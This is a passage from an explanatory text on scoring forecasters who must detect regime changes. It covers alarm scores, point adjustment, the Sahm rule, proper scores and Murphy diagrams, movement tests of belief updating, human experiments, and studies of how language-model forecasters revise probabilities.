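| B | 0 | −1 | −0.11 | −1.11 |

B noticed the change after 20 days but scores lower than C, who never noticed it. If the question had lasted 500 days, the window would have been 50 days wide and B's alarm would have earned 0.24. Lavin and Ahmad found that final scores barely changed with windows from 5% to 20% of the file, but they used their own data and detectors.

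*No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) also criticises the windows, because a larger window lets false alarms count as hits. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that the preference for early detection is fixed, although in some settings, such as firing a missile, it is better to wait for certainty. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) finds that the scoring function does not clearly cover every situation.

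In the original results, Numenta's own detector came first with 64.7, and a detector with random scores got 16.8. The random detector beat one that never raises an alarm because the benchmark chose each detector's best threshold on the same data it used for scoring. A judge who picks each forecaster's best threshold after the event makes the same mistake.

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) checks 37 measures against nine reasonable-seeming properties, such as preferring the earlier of two otherwise equal alarms. The Numenta score has that property, but none of the 37 has all nine. The paper introduces a new measure, ALARM, that satisfies a refined version of the list. The judge still has to choose how many false alarms one detection makes up for, which is two by default. With that default and the five questions joined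 end to end, A scores about 1.6, B 1.5, C 0 and D −1. The 18 days between A and B hardly affect the scores because, under the default formula, the reward for being early halves with each day of delay.

#### Point adjustment

For years, researchers comparing anomaly detectors used point adjustment, which counts a whole unusual stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. The idea is that one alert is enough for somebody to react. Researchers then computed the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are unusual) with recall (the share of unusual readings that are flagged). In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

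But long stretches are easy to hit by accident. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) shows that a detector flagging each reading at random with probability *α* hits a window of *W* readings with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)^*W*. If it flags 1% of readings, it hits a stretch of 100 readings 63% of the time, and point adjustment then credits it with detecting all 100. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmarks after point adjustment, and came last without it.

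*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one fix, which is to credit the stretch only if the detector flags one of the first few readings in it. This makes lucky hits rarer and also penalises delay.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) used detectors with no skill to test the measures that have replaced point adjustment. Under every new measure, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the 250 data series. But on one popular measure, which gives credit for near misses, the best of three random attempts came that close on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Taking the best of several attempts helped much less on measures based on precision.

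The same lesson applies to forecasts. Suppose a judge credits a forecaster with detecting a year-long recession if the monthly forecast crosses the threshold in any month of it. A forecaster whose number crosses the threshold at random in one month out of twenty will get credit for detecting 46% of such recessions.

#### The signals approach to financial crises

In the late 1990s the economists Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart developed a way to choose warning thresholds for currency crises. An indicator, such as export growth, gives a signal in any month it crosses its threshold. The signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and false otherwise. For each indicator they chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal, so it is 1 for random signals.

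The ratio rewards signals that are rarely false, and can therefore reward near silence. Imagine 1,000 months of data with ten crises, so that 240 months fall in the two years before a crisis and 760 are calm:

| Threshold | Signals in pre-crisis months | Signals in calm months | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 (5%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.11 |
| Low | 144 (60%) | 114 (15%) | 0.25 |

The high threshold scores better, even though all 12 of its good signals could have come before a single crisis. The ratio also does not account for timing within the 24 months, so a signal 23 months before a crisis counts the same as one in the last month.

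Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken of the European Central Bank later replaced the ratio with a sum of the share of missed signals and the share of false signals, each weighted by how much the policymaker dislikes that error. With equal weights, the high threshold has a loss of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.50 for never signalling, and the low threshold has a loss of 0.28.

### The Sahm rule as a test case

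The Sahm rule is an alarm rule used in practice. Unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months was 3.60%. The gap of 0.53 points was just over the rule's threshold of 0.50, so the alarm came when the government published the July figure on 2 August.

The gap peaked at 0.57 in August, fell to 0.50 in September and was back below the threshold in October. Output grew through the rest of the year and no recession followed. Claudia Sahm said at the time that the country was not in a recession and that her rule was probably overstating the weakness. Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work, and immigration had added many job seekers in 2024.

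The Sahm rule detected all nine recessions since 1960 and rarely raised a false alarm. It raised about one false alarm per 30 calm years if only the alarms of 1976 and 2024 count as false, and about one per 15 if the two alarms shortly before the recessions of 1960 and 1969 also count. But Sahm published the rule in 2019, when eight of the nine recessions were already in the data, and a rule chosen on past recessions will naturally fit them. Since then it has raised one correct alarm and one false one.

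The correct alarm, in 2020, also shows how misleading a short delay can be. The recession's first month was March and the rule crossed its threshold in the April data, a delay of about a month. But the April figure came out on 8 May, after what turned out to be the last month of the recession. A government that used the rule to send out stimulus payments would still have been a month ahead of the NBER's announcement.

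A threshold of 0.6 would have avoided the 2024 alarm but delayed some of the correct ones. Nobody had a reason to choose it before 2024.

Alarm scores can also mislead when governments act on the alarms. If an alarm leads to a stimulus that prevents the recession, it will count as a false alarm. This probably did not happen in 2024. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by half a point that September, but rate cuts take many months to affect the economy, and output was already growing well.

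### Are only proper scores safe?

Critics object to alarm scores because forecasters can improve them by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a judge raises an alarm when a forecast exceeds 50%, deducts one point for each day of delay and five for a false alarm, and will learn in ten days whether the regime has changed. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects to lose 0.4 × 10 = 4 points by reporting 40%, but only 0.6 × 5 = 3 points by reporting any number above 50%. Proper scores remove this incentive to misreport, so some people would use only proper scores.

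The case for alarm scores is that users act on alarms. Tematelewo rejects accuracy on daily readings as a measure for people who run rain gauges, because they need to know how soon a technician can set out. Foo and Chang make a similar point about drought. In Texas, their network's error in forecasting the next day's rain was 0.816, against 0.814 for a standard network, yet monitoring its internal state gave a drought alarm months before the index did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alarm came from the network's internal state and not from its rainfall forecasts, which were about as good as the standard network's.

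#### Cost ratios

A proper score is a sum of alarm scores, so the two positions are closer than they look. Suppose a user pays a fixed cost for each day of preparation and suffers a larger loss on each day when preparation was needed but not made. The cost divided by the loss is the user's cost ratio, *θ*. The user does best by preparing whenever the probability that preparation is needed is above *θ*. In units of the loss, a day of needless preparation wastes *θ*, and a day of missing preparation wastes 1 − *θ*.

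In the shading example, forecasters lost five points for a false alarm and ten for a missed change, so the break-even belief was 5/(5 + 10), or one third. If the judge had set the threshold at one third instead of one half, honest reporting would have been the best policy. But a single threshold gives forecasters no reason to distinguish 34% from 99%, because both trigger the same alarm and get the same score.

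The Brier score is twice the total waste over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, a connection the meteorologist Allan Murphy pointed out in the 1960s. If the event does not happen, a forecast of *p* wastes *θ* for every user with a cost ratio *θ* below *p*, which adds up to *p*²/2. If it does happen, the total is (1 − *p*)²/2. The logarithmic score is a similar sum that gives more weight to users with very low or very high cost ratios.

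In 2016 Werner Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting the waste against the cost ratio, and called the plot a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster wastes less than another at some cost ratios and never more, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score. If the lines cross, different proper scores can disagree. For the running example, the waste summed over all 500 question-days is:

| Cost ratio | A | B | C | D |
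|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 31.5 | 45 | 100 | 40 |
| 40% | 25.2 | 36 | 160 | 40 |
| 60% | 16.8 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

A is never worse than D, so no proper score can put D ahead of A. D is better than B for users with cost ratios between one fifth and one third. The hospital that would accept some unnecessary preparations is in that group if a day of preparation costs it, say, a quarter as much as a day of being caught unprepared. B is the best of the four for users who act only when they are nearly certain.

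#### How far the bridge holds

Like the daily-average Brier score, the Murphy diagram ignores the change date, so it charges A, B and D for the first 40 days of the changed question. The remedy is to ask a different question every day: has the regime changed by now? The answer is "no" until the change date and "yes" afterwards, and a proper score on that question is fair once the judge has settled the date. At a cost ratio of *θ*, the waste is then

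*θ* × (days of false alarm) + (1 − *θ*) × (days of delay),

which is a delay score and a proper score at the same time. If the four forecasters had given the same numbers in answer to this question, their average Brier scores would be:

| Forecaster | Changed question | All five questions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| A | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.145 | 0.061 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On the changed question, the ranking now follows speed, and C no longer wins by sitting at 50%.

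The formula also applies to the earlier comparison of A and D. D has 40 days of false alarm and A has two days of delay, so D wastes less only if 40*θ* is below 2(1 − *θ*). That requires a cost ratio under 4.8%, which is equivalent to a false alarm costing less than half a day of delay. Users with so low a cost ratio are the only ones who would prefer D, but a 50% threshold is wrong for them. They should act on any probability above 4.8%, and all four forecasters were above that from the first day.

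The formula doesn't work when each alarm has a fixed cost, such as a technician's trip, that is the same however long the alarm lasts. It counts cost by the day, so ten one-day false alarms cost the same as one ten-day false alarm. In the row for a cost ratio of 25%, D has a lower cost than B, 40 to 45. But D raised five alarms and B raised one, so adding a charge of 2 per alarm brings D to 50 and B to 47, which makes B the better of the two.

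When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting can also be worthwhile. The right moment to act then depends on how much forecasters are likely to learn from the next day's data as well as on the cost ratio, so a judge cannot derive the threshold from costs alone. In that case it is better to ask forecasters for both a probability and a separate declaration of when they would act. The judge scores the probability with a proper rule and the declaration with the costs announced in advance. A forecaster who wants to raise an alarm at 40% can then do so without inflating the reported probability to 51%.

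## Testing whether forecasters revise too slowly or too much

Without an agreed change date, a judge cannot measure how long a forecaster took to detect the change. But economists have developed tests that use only the forecast record to check whether the revisions look like those of someone who uses evidence correctly.

### Revisions that nobody could predict

Someone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The analyst in an earlier example, who gave an event a 20% chance on Monday, had a one in four chance of raising the forecast to 60% on Tuesday and would otherwise lower it to 6.7%. The expected forecast for Tuesday was therefore 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% = 20%, the same as Monday's. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The forecasts of anyone who updates by the rules of probability form a martingale.

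The economist William Nordhaus built a test on this idea in 1987. He called a forecast weakly efficient if nobody could improve it using only the forecaster's own earlier forecasts. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, applied this condition to probabilities and proved that the average revision must then be zero, as must the average product of consecutive revisions.

A positive average product suggests sluggishness. If news justifies a move from 20% to 80% but the forecaster moves by 20 points a day for three days, anyone who knows this habit can predict the second and third moves from the first. A negative average product suggests noise or overreaction. On each calm question in the running example, D went up by 60 points and then down by 60.

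Testing whether forecasters revise too slowly or too much requires many forecast records, chosen without regard to outcome. On 25 October 2012 the US National Hurricane Center gave a 14% chance of winds above 34 knots in New York City on the 29th. Its daily forecasts then rose to 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and Hurricane Sandy arrived. The steady rise does not by itself show that the Center revised too slowly, because any forecast that starts at 14% has to climb to 100% if the storm hits. Testing for that requires records that also include the storms that missed.

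The test also requires every forecast in the record to be about the same event. Regnier distinguishes forecasts of a fixed event from rolling forecasts, such as the chance of a gale two days from now, which refer to a new event every day. Goldman Sachs' forecast of a recession within twelve months was a rolling forecast. So is a daily estimate of the probability that the regime has changed by now, which should drift upwards when there is no news, because each day brings another chance of a change. To test revisions, a judge should ask whether the regime will have changed by a fixed date, such as 31 December.

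Regime changes can also make rational forecasters look biased. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, study economic models in which this happens. If a slump has a 2% chance of starting in any month, a forecaster who allows for that risk will predict slightly too little growth in every month of a long expansion, and far too much in the month the slump begins. Someone who tests only forecasts from the expansion will find errors that all go the same way, even though the forecaster was rational.

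### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a more powerful test from the martingale property. It compares two quantities:

- The movement of a record is the sum of its squared revisions.
- The uncertainty of a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty of the first forecast minus that of the last.

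For a rational forecaster, movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) equals the reduction in uncertainty, p(1 − p), on average. For example, someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

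The proof takes three steps:

1. Let *p* be today's forecast and *p*′ tomorrow's. The movement minus the uncertainty reduction is (*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)].
2. Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).
3. The forecaster already knows 2*p* − 1 today, and the expected value of *p* − *p*′ is zero because the forecasts form a martingale. The expected difference is therefore zero for every revision, and so for the whole record.

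If the record ends with the outcome, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement equals the uncertainty of the opening forecast. The formula in step 2 shows that the difference is positive when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% and negative when they tend to drift away from it.

In the running example, the final move to 0% or 100% counts as a revision. On the changed question, A moved from 20% to 80% and then to 100%, for a movement of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. On each calm question, A moved only from 20% to 0%, which adds 0.04. The uncertainty of each opening forecast was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 0.80 over the five questions.

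| Forecaster | Movement, changed question | Movement, each calm question | Total movement | Uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.565 | 0.04 | 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.44 | 0.80 | 4.3 |

False alarms made D move more than four times as much as its growing certainty justified. C has a perfect ratio but detected nothing. The formula in step 2 is always zero when the forecast is 50%, so a forecaster who stays at 50% until the end will pass the test whatever happens.

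The test does not measure speed. If B had made its big revision on day 41 or day 99 instead of day 61, every number in the table would be the same. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who ignores a piece of news still passes, because the record looks the same as that of a rational person who never received it.

A judge can come closer to measuring speed by using outside information. A rational forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable from anything the forecaster could have known, including other people's forecasts. If A's revisions regularly predicted B's revisions 18 days later, and B could see A's forecasts, then B was slow to use available information. The judge doesn't need to know when each regime change happened to make this comparison, but does need data covering many changes.

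### How much evidence the movement test needs

A's ratio of 0.70 does not show that A revises too little. Over 20 questions, a calibrated forecaster who starts at 20% and sometimes jumps to 80% would on average make five jumps, one of them wrong, and movement and uncertainty reduction would both total 3.2. A jumped only once, and that jump proved right.

To test for significance, the judge adds up the differences from step 2 for all revisions and divides by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a rational forecaster with enough data, the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A gets −0.5, B −0.1 and D 2.4, so only D falls outside that range. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the total movement is at least 3, and only D meets that condition.

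A single record rarely proves that a forecaster revises too slowly or too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a record that opens at 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 2.69. The same formula gives 2.18 for a record that opens at 20%, while D's movement on a calm question was 0.76. The ratio also varies a lot between single records. The Hurricane Center's forecasts for Sandy have a ratio of 1.7. In July 2012, the New York Times' FiveThirtyEight blog gave Republicans a 42.5% chance of winning the Senate. Its forecast rose to 55% and then fell to 4.7% by election day, for a ratio of 0.47.

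A single record cannot show that a forecaster revised too little, however small the revisions. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives a 20% chance of a change within 100 days and lowers the forecast slightly on each quiet day. If no change comes, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is below 0.01. On the rarer questions where the change does come, the forecast makes one large jump, which makes up for the small movement on the others. Testing only quiet periods will therefore make good forecasters look too slow to revise.

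The movement test works well on larger samples. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, forecasters gave each signal only 85% of its proper weight. With 100 records, the movement test detected this bias 63% of the time, while the best test based on successive revisions detected it 14% of the time. With ten records, the rates were 13% and 8%. Both tests were poor at detecting a wrong starting point. When forecasters began at 60% instead of the correct 50% but then updated properly, the movement test detected the error only 6% of the time.

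The movement test also finds errors that calibration checks miss. A forecaster who considers only the latest signal can be perfectly calibrated, since the events they call 75% likely happen 75% of the time. But their forecasts keep swinging without settling, so their movement far exceeds their uncertainty reduction.

To test whether forecasters revise their estimates of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, too much or too little, we need to know how uncertain they are as well as their best guess. A forecast that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 is suspicious if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if the outcome could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of such a forecast equals the expected fall in its variance, so forecasters have to report their uncertainty too.

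### How people respond to signs of change

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested people on a task where the right answer is known exactly. A computer draws balls from an urn of mostly red balls, and before each draw it may switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched 18 sequences of ten draws. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the computer had switched. A quadratic scoring rule, equivalent to the Brier score, determined their pay.

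The experimenters told everyone two facts about each sequence. One was the mix of the urns, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. The other was the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. Both matter a great deal. If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch should be 3% with 60/40 urns and a 2% switching chance:

0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 0.03.

With 90/10 urns and a 20% switching chance, the same ball should raise the probability to 69%.

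Participants varied their revisions far too little between settings. After a blue ball, the typical correct revision was 5.6 points in the noisiest and most stable setting and 23.1 points in the clearest and least stable one, but people revised by 2.2 and 11.6 points. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, most of all where the signals were clearest and changes most frequent. Practice helped somewhat at first but did not remove the pattern.

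Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond to the signal they see and pay too little attention to how reliable it is and how often changes happen. The theory predicts where underreaction will be worse, but not whether people will underreact or overreact overall. A second experiment, with 32 people, showed that random error could not be the only cause of the pattern. Random error could contribute because someone who should say 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards, so Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final answer was always between about 40% and 60%. People still tended to overreact in noisy, stable settings and underreact in clear, unstable ones.

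In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. The best strategy is to switch to predicting blue once a change is more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, people switched when the true probability of a change was only 11% on average. In the clearest and least stable setting, they waited until it was 90%. The second figure is so high partly because a single ball can move the probability from far below 50% to far above it, so even a perfect player would often switch well above 50%. These jumps can't explain why people switched at 11% in the first setting. Across all settings, people changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

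Later experiments showed a similar pattern. In the first experiment of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, 30 people did a version of the task and overreacted most when signals were noisy and changes were rare. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence in an experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets.

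If the laboratory results carry over, the same person can be too quick to announce one kind of regime change and too slow to announce another. The experiments found the most false alarms when changes were rare and the data were noisy, as is the case when forecasters use monthly statistics to detect recessions. A forecaster's record on recessions may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they would notice a change that occurs often and leaves clear signs.

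### Forecasters outside the laboratory

In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to the IARPA forecasting tournament, using 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical questions. The ratio was 1.20, meaning the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a forecast of 50%. The tendency persisted within individuals. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

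The tournament paid people for participation, not accuracy, which may have encouraged needless revisions. For comparison, the win probabilities that the baseball website Fangraphs calculates by algorithm after every play had a ratio of 0.93. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05 after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Atanasov and colleagues found small, frequent revisions among the most accurate forecasters. Such revisions keep movement low because the test squares each one. A rise of 60 percentage points in one step adds 0.36 to the movement, but the same rise in ten steps of six points adds only 0.036. Small steps are right if the news arrives in small pieces, but if it arrives all at once, ten small steps in the same direction are a sign that the forecaster is revising too slowly.

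The average of many forecasts is often sluggish even if the individual forecasters are not. Suppose news justifies a move from 20% to 80%, and each month half of the forecasters who haven't yet noticed it notice and immediately move to 80%. The average rises to 50%, then 65%, then 72.5%. Its revisions are easy to predict, although no forecaster revises more than once.

In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found this pattern in surveys of professional forecasters. When the average forecast of US inflation rose by one point, inflation tended to come out about 1.2 points above the revised forecast. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters in such surveys typically overreact to news, although the average underreacts. A judge who compares an individual with the consensus should therefore expect the consensus to react late, and should not treat the individual's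 larger revisions as errors just because the consensus moved less.

### How language models respond to evidence

Experiments on AI forecasters have found both underreaction and overreaction, partly because they measure different things.

Yuan and colleagues gave small open models 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item, and compared their revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. The models revised too little, and their direction (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's only 21% to 35% of the time. When asked for only the direction, not a probability, the best model matched it 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, instead of the latest item, did not help and often made the larger models worse, because they began to predict upward movement where the crowd had not moved.

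The models reported probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which may explain part of the underreaction because the scale is too coarse to show a shift of a few percentage points. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the results are weak evidence about what the best forecasters now do.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested stronger models and found that they overreacted. Each model read a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active, followed by up to 16 results from related experiments. At each stage, it stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers measured each revision as a change in the log odds, the same unit of evidence that a CUSUM adds up. They checked how much more often the hypothesis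 turned out to be true after large upward revisions than after tiny ones from a similar starting probability.

The result is a slope, where 1 means that revisions are the right size on average and anything below 1 means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The slopes ranged from 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first, to 0.89, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. At a slope of 0.5, a model that moves from 50% to 80% should have moved only to 67%, and at 0.13 only to 54%.

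Random variation between answers also lowers the slope, since a revision that is only noise is unrelated to the truth. Unlike most news about regime changes, the evidence came in short structured summaries, and exactly half of the hypotheses were true. It is therefore unclear how much the same models would overreact to news.

The more accurate models did not necessarily revise by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3 with proper scoring rules. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a slope of only 0.41, while the version with a slope of 0.89 was less accurate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, mainly because their probabilities were generally too low.

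The order and combination of the evidence also affected the odds, although neither should. A supporting result and an opposing one should together shift the log odds by the sum of their separate effects. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3's odds differed from the odds implied by that sum by a factor of 5.7 on average. For two of the trained versions, the factor was less than 1.3.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a language model's starting belief predicts how it revises that belief while reasoning. They had another model judge the beliefs expressed at the beginning and end of the reasoning, then regressed the change on the starting belief. For a rational forecaster the slope is zero. They found positive slopes across models including GPT-4o and Llama 4, so high probabilities tended to rise further and low ones to fall further, which corresponds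 to a ratio below 1 in the movement test. The effect was among the strongest on forecasting questions, and models with larger slopes had worse Brier scores.

These revisions suggest that reasoning longer about the same facts can make a model more confident without justification. They happened within a single answer, often with no new evidence, so they do not show how a model would respond to a month of news.

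Clear feedback is easier for models to use. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a card-sorting game in which players must discover a hidden rule that changes without notice. Most of the models responded more strongly than people to both success and failure, which suggests faster adaptation. Every card gives a clear signal and the rule changes often. Massey and Wu found that people react most slowly in this kind of setting.

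### Variation between runs

An AI forecaster can give different answers to the same question on the same day, even with access to the same evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents search for information independently. Their searches can differ considerably, so another agent investigates the disagreements before the system combines the forecasts. The system also corrects a tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%.

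Even modest random variation between runs can dominate the result of the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance *σ*² adds 2*σ*² to the expected excess movement at every revision. Suppose an AI system answers a question once a day for 100 days, starting around 20%, and its answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise adds 100 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.50 to a movement that should average 0.16, so the ratio is about 4, nearly as high as D's, even if the system weighed every piece of news correctly.

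Averaging ten runs a day would reduce the noise to a tenth and the ratio to about 1.3. The judge can also keep only one forecast a week and see whether the ratio drops sharply, which is a sign of noise. Movement caused by real news should still match the uncertainty reduction, but fewer revisions add less noise, so the ratio in this example falls to about 1.4.

A system can also reduce the variation by keeping track of its own beliefs. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after every search. On 400 past questions it outperformed the leading methods it was compared with. Its design does not guarantee that the revisions follow the rules of probability. Applying Bayes' rule does not help much if the model misjudges the evidence, and the forecasts became less accurate when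 the developers had the model estimate the strength of each piece of evidence and then applied the rule.

Most benchmarks for AI forecasters score each forecast separately and do not examine how it changed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks cannot show whether a system would notice a regime change, because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It proposes feeding a system a continuous stream of data with unmarked sudden and gradual changes, and recording how many it detects, how long it takes to respond and how often it reports a change that did not happen.

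Goel and colleagues' FutureSim comes closest to this among the forecasting benchmarks. Its agents can revise their forecasts daily, so a judge could run the movement test on their records if leaked answers don't distort them. But FutureSim scores agents on their accuracy on each question, and it has no dated regime changes from which to measure detection delay.

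## Comparing forecasters when regime changes are rare

In the running example, A noticed the change 18 days before B. But that was a single change, and A may have read the right article first by luck. To show that A is generally faster, a judge needs many more changes than most records contain.

### How many changes a comparison needs

Detection delays vary a lot, often by about as much as their mean. Suppose one forecaster's true average delay is 10 days and another's is 15, and both have a standard deviation of 12.5 days. The judge accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. If each forecaster faces a separate set of changes, each set must contain

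*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / Δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 156 / 25 ≈ 98

changes. Here *σ* is the standard deviation, Δ is the gap between the averages, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The United States had twelve recessions between 1947 and 2021, or one about every six years, so 98 recessions would take about 600 years.

Scoring both forecasters on the same changes helps because some changes are hard for everybody to spot. If the two forecasters' delays have a correlation of *ρ*, the judge needs only 1 − *ρ* times as many changes. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the number from 98 to about 20. If each forecaster's standard deviation equals its mean delay, with means of 10 and 15 days, the number is 27. Smaller gaps need many more changes. Telling a mean delay of 10 days from one of 12 takes about 95 at the same correlation.

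When there are very few regime changes, the judge can count how often each forecaster detected the change first. If two forecasters are equally fast, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of them will be first on all five of five changes, which is just above the 5% significance threshold. Being first on six out of six changes, or ten out of twelve, meets the threshold.

Detection delays are comparable only between forecasters with similar false-alarm rates, and measuring those rates also takes time. By a similar calculation, distinguishing a forecaster who averages one false alarm a year from one who averages one every two years requires about 47 years of forecasts from each, all without a regime change.

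### Where more changes can come from

Simulation is the easiest source of additional regime changes. The judge can plant thousands of changes on known days, as Foo and Chang did with droughts, and calculate the shortest achievable delay for each. The same method can produce growth curves for AI capabilities with a planted acceleration. But the forecasters face only the kinds of change and noise that the judge thought to include, and they have no news to read. Massey and Wu's experiments also suggest that results from one setting may not carry over to another.

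In a historical replay, the judge shows forecasters old data one release at a time, as first published. Agyekum and Obese evaluated inflation models this way on just over 200 past months. The data are realistic, but replay creates no new regime changes. There are still only twelve recessions, and a person who replays 2008 already knows what happened.

Questions that last a few months can supply new outcomes quickly, and AI can now write them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents checked the drafts for quality and ambiguity, leaving 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. Agents looked up the answers the following January. An expert who checked 100 of the questions found two wrong answers and two questions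 the system should have annulled. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were usable and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. For comparison, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 with 0.149. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 0.179. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155, and its uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5's. But both models answered the same questions, and GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of random resamples of them.

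Comparing forecasters requires many questions because each one provides little information. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Showing that the first has the better Brier score takes about 660 independent questions at the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

However, most of these questions are about single events, not lasting changes. For questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. The models also forecast each question only once, so their detection delays can't be measured unless a judge collects new forecasts every day.

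Resolution errors matter more when changes are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions contain a real change and the resolver gets 2% of all answers wrong. It will correctly record 49 changes and record 19 that never happened, so 28% of the recorded changes are false. A forecaster who rightly forecast no change on those 19 questions would appear to have missed 19 changes.

Pooling changes from different domains, such as recessions, epidemics and elections, enlarges the sample further, but the judge then has to put delays on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by the shortest achievable delay. Pooled accuracy scores can also favour a forecaster who is worse at predicting rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event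 perfectly but forecasts the base rate on the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who forecasts the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets about 0.10, which is the better score.

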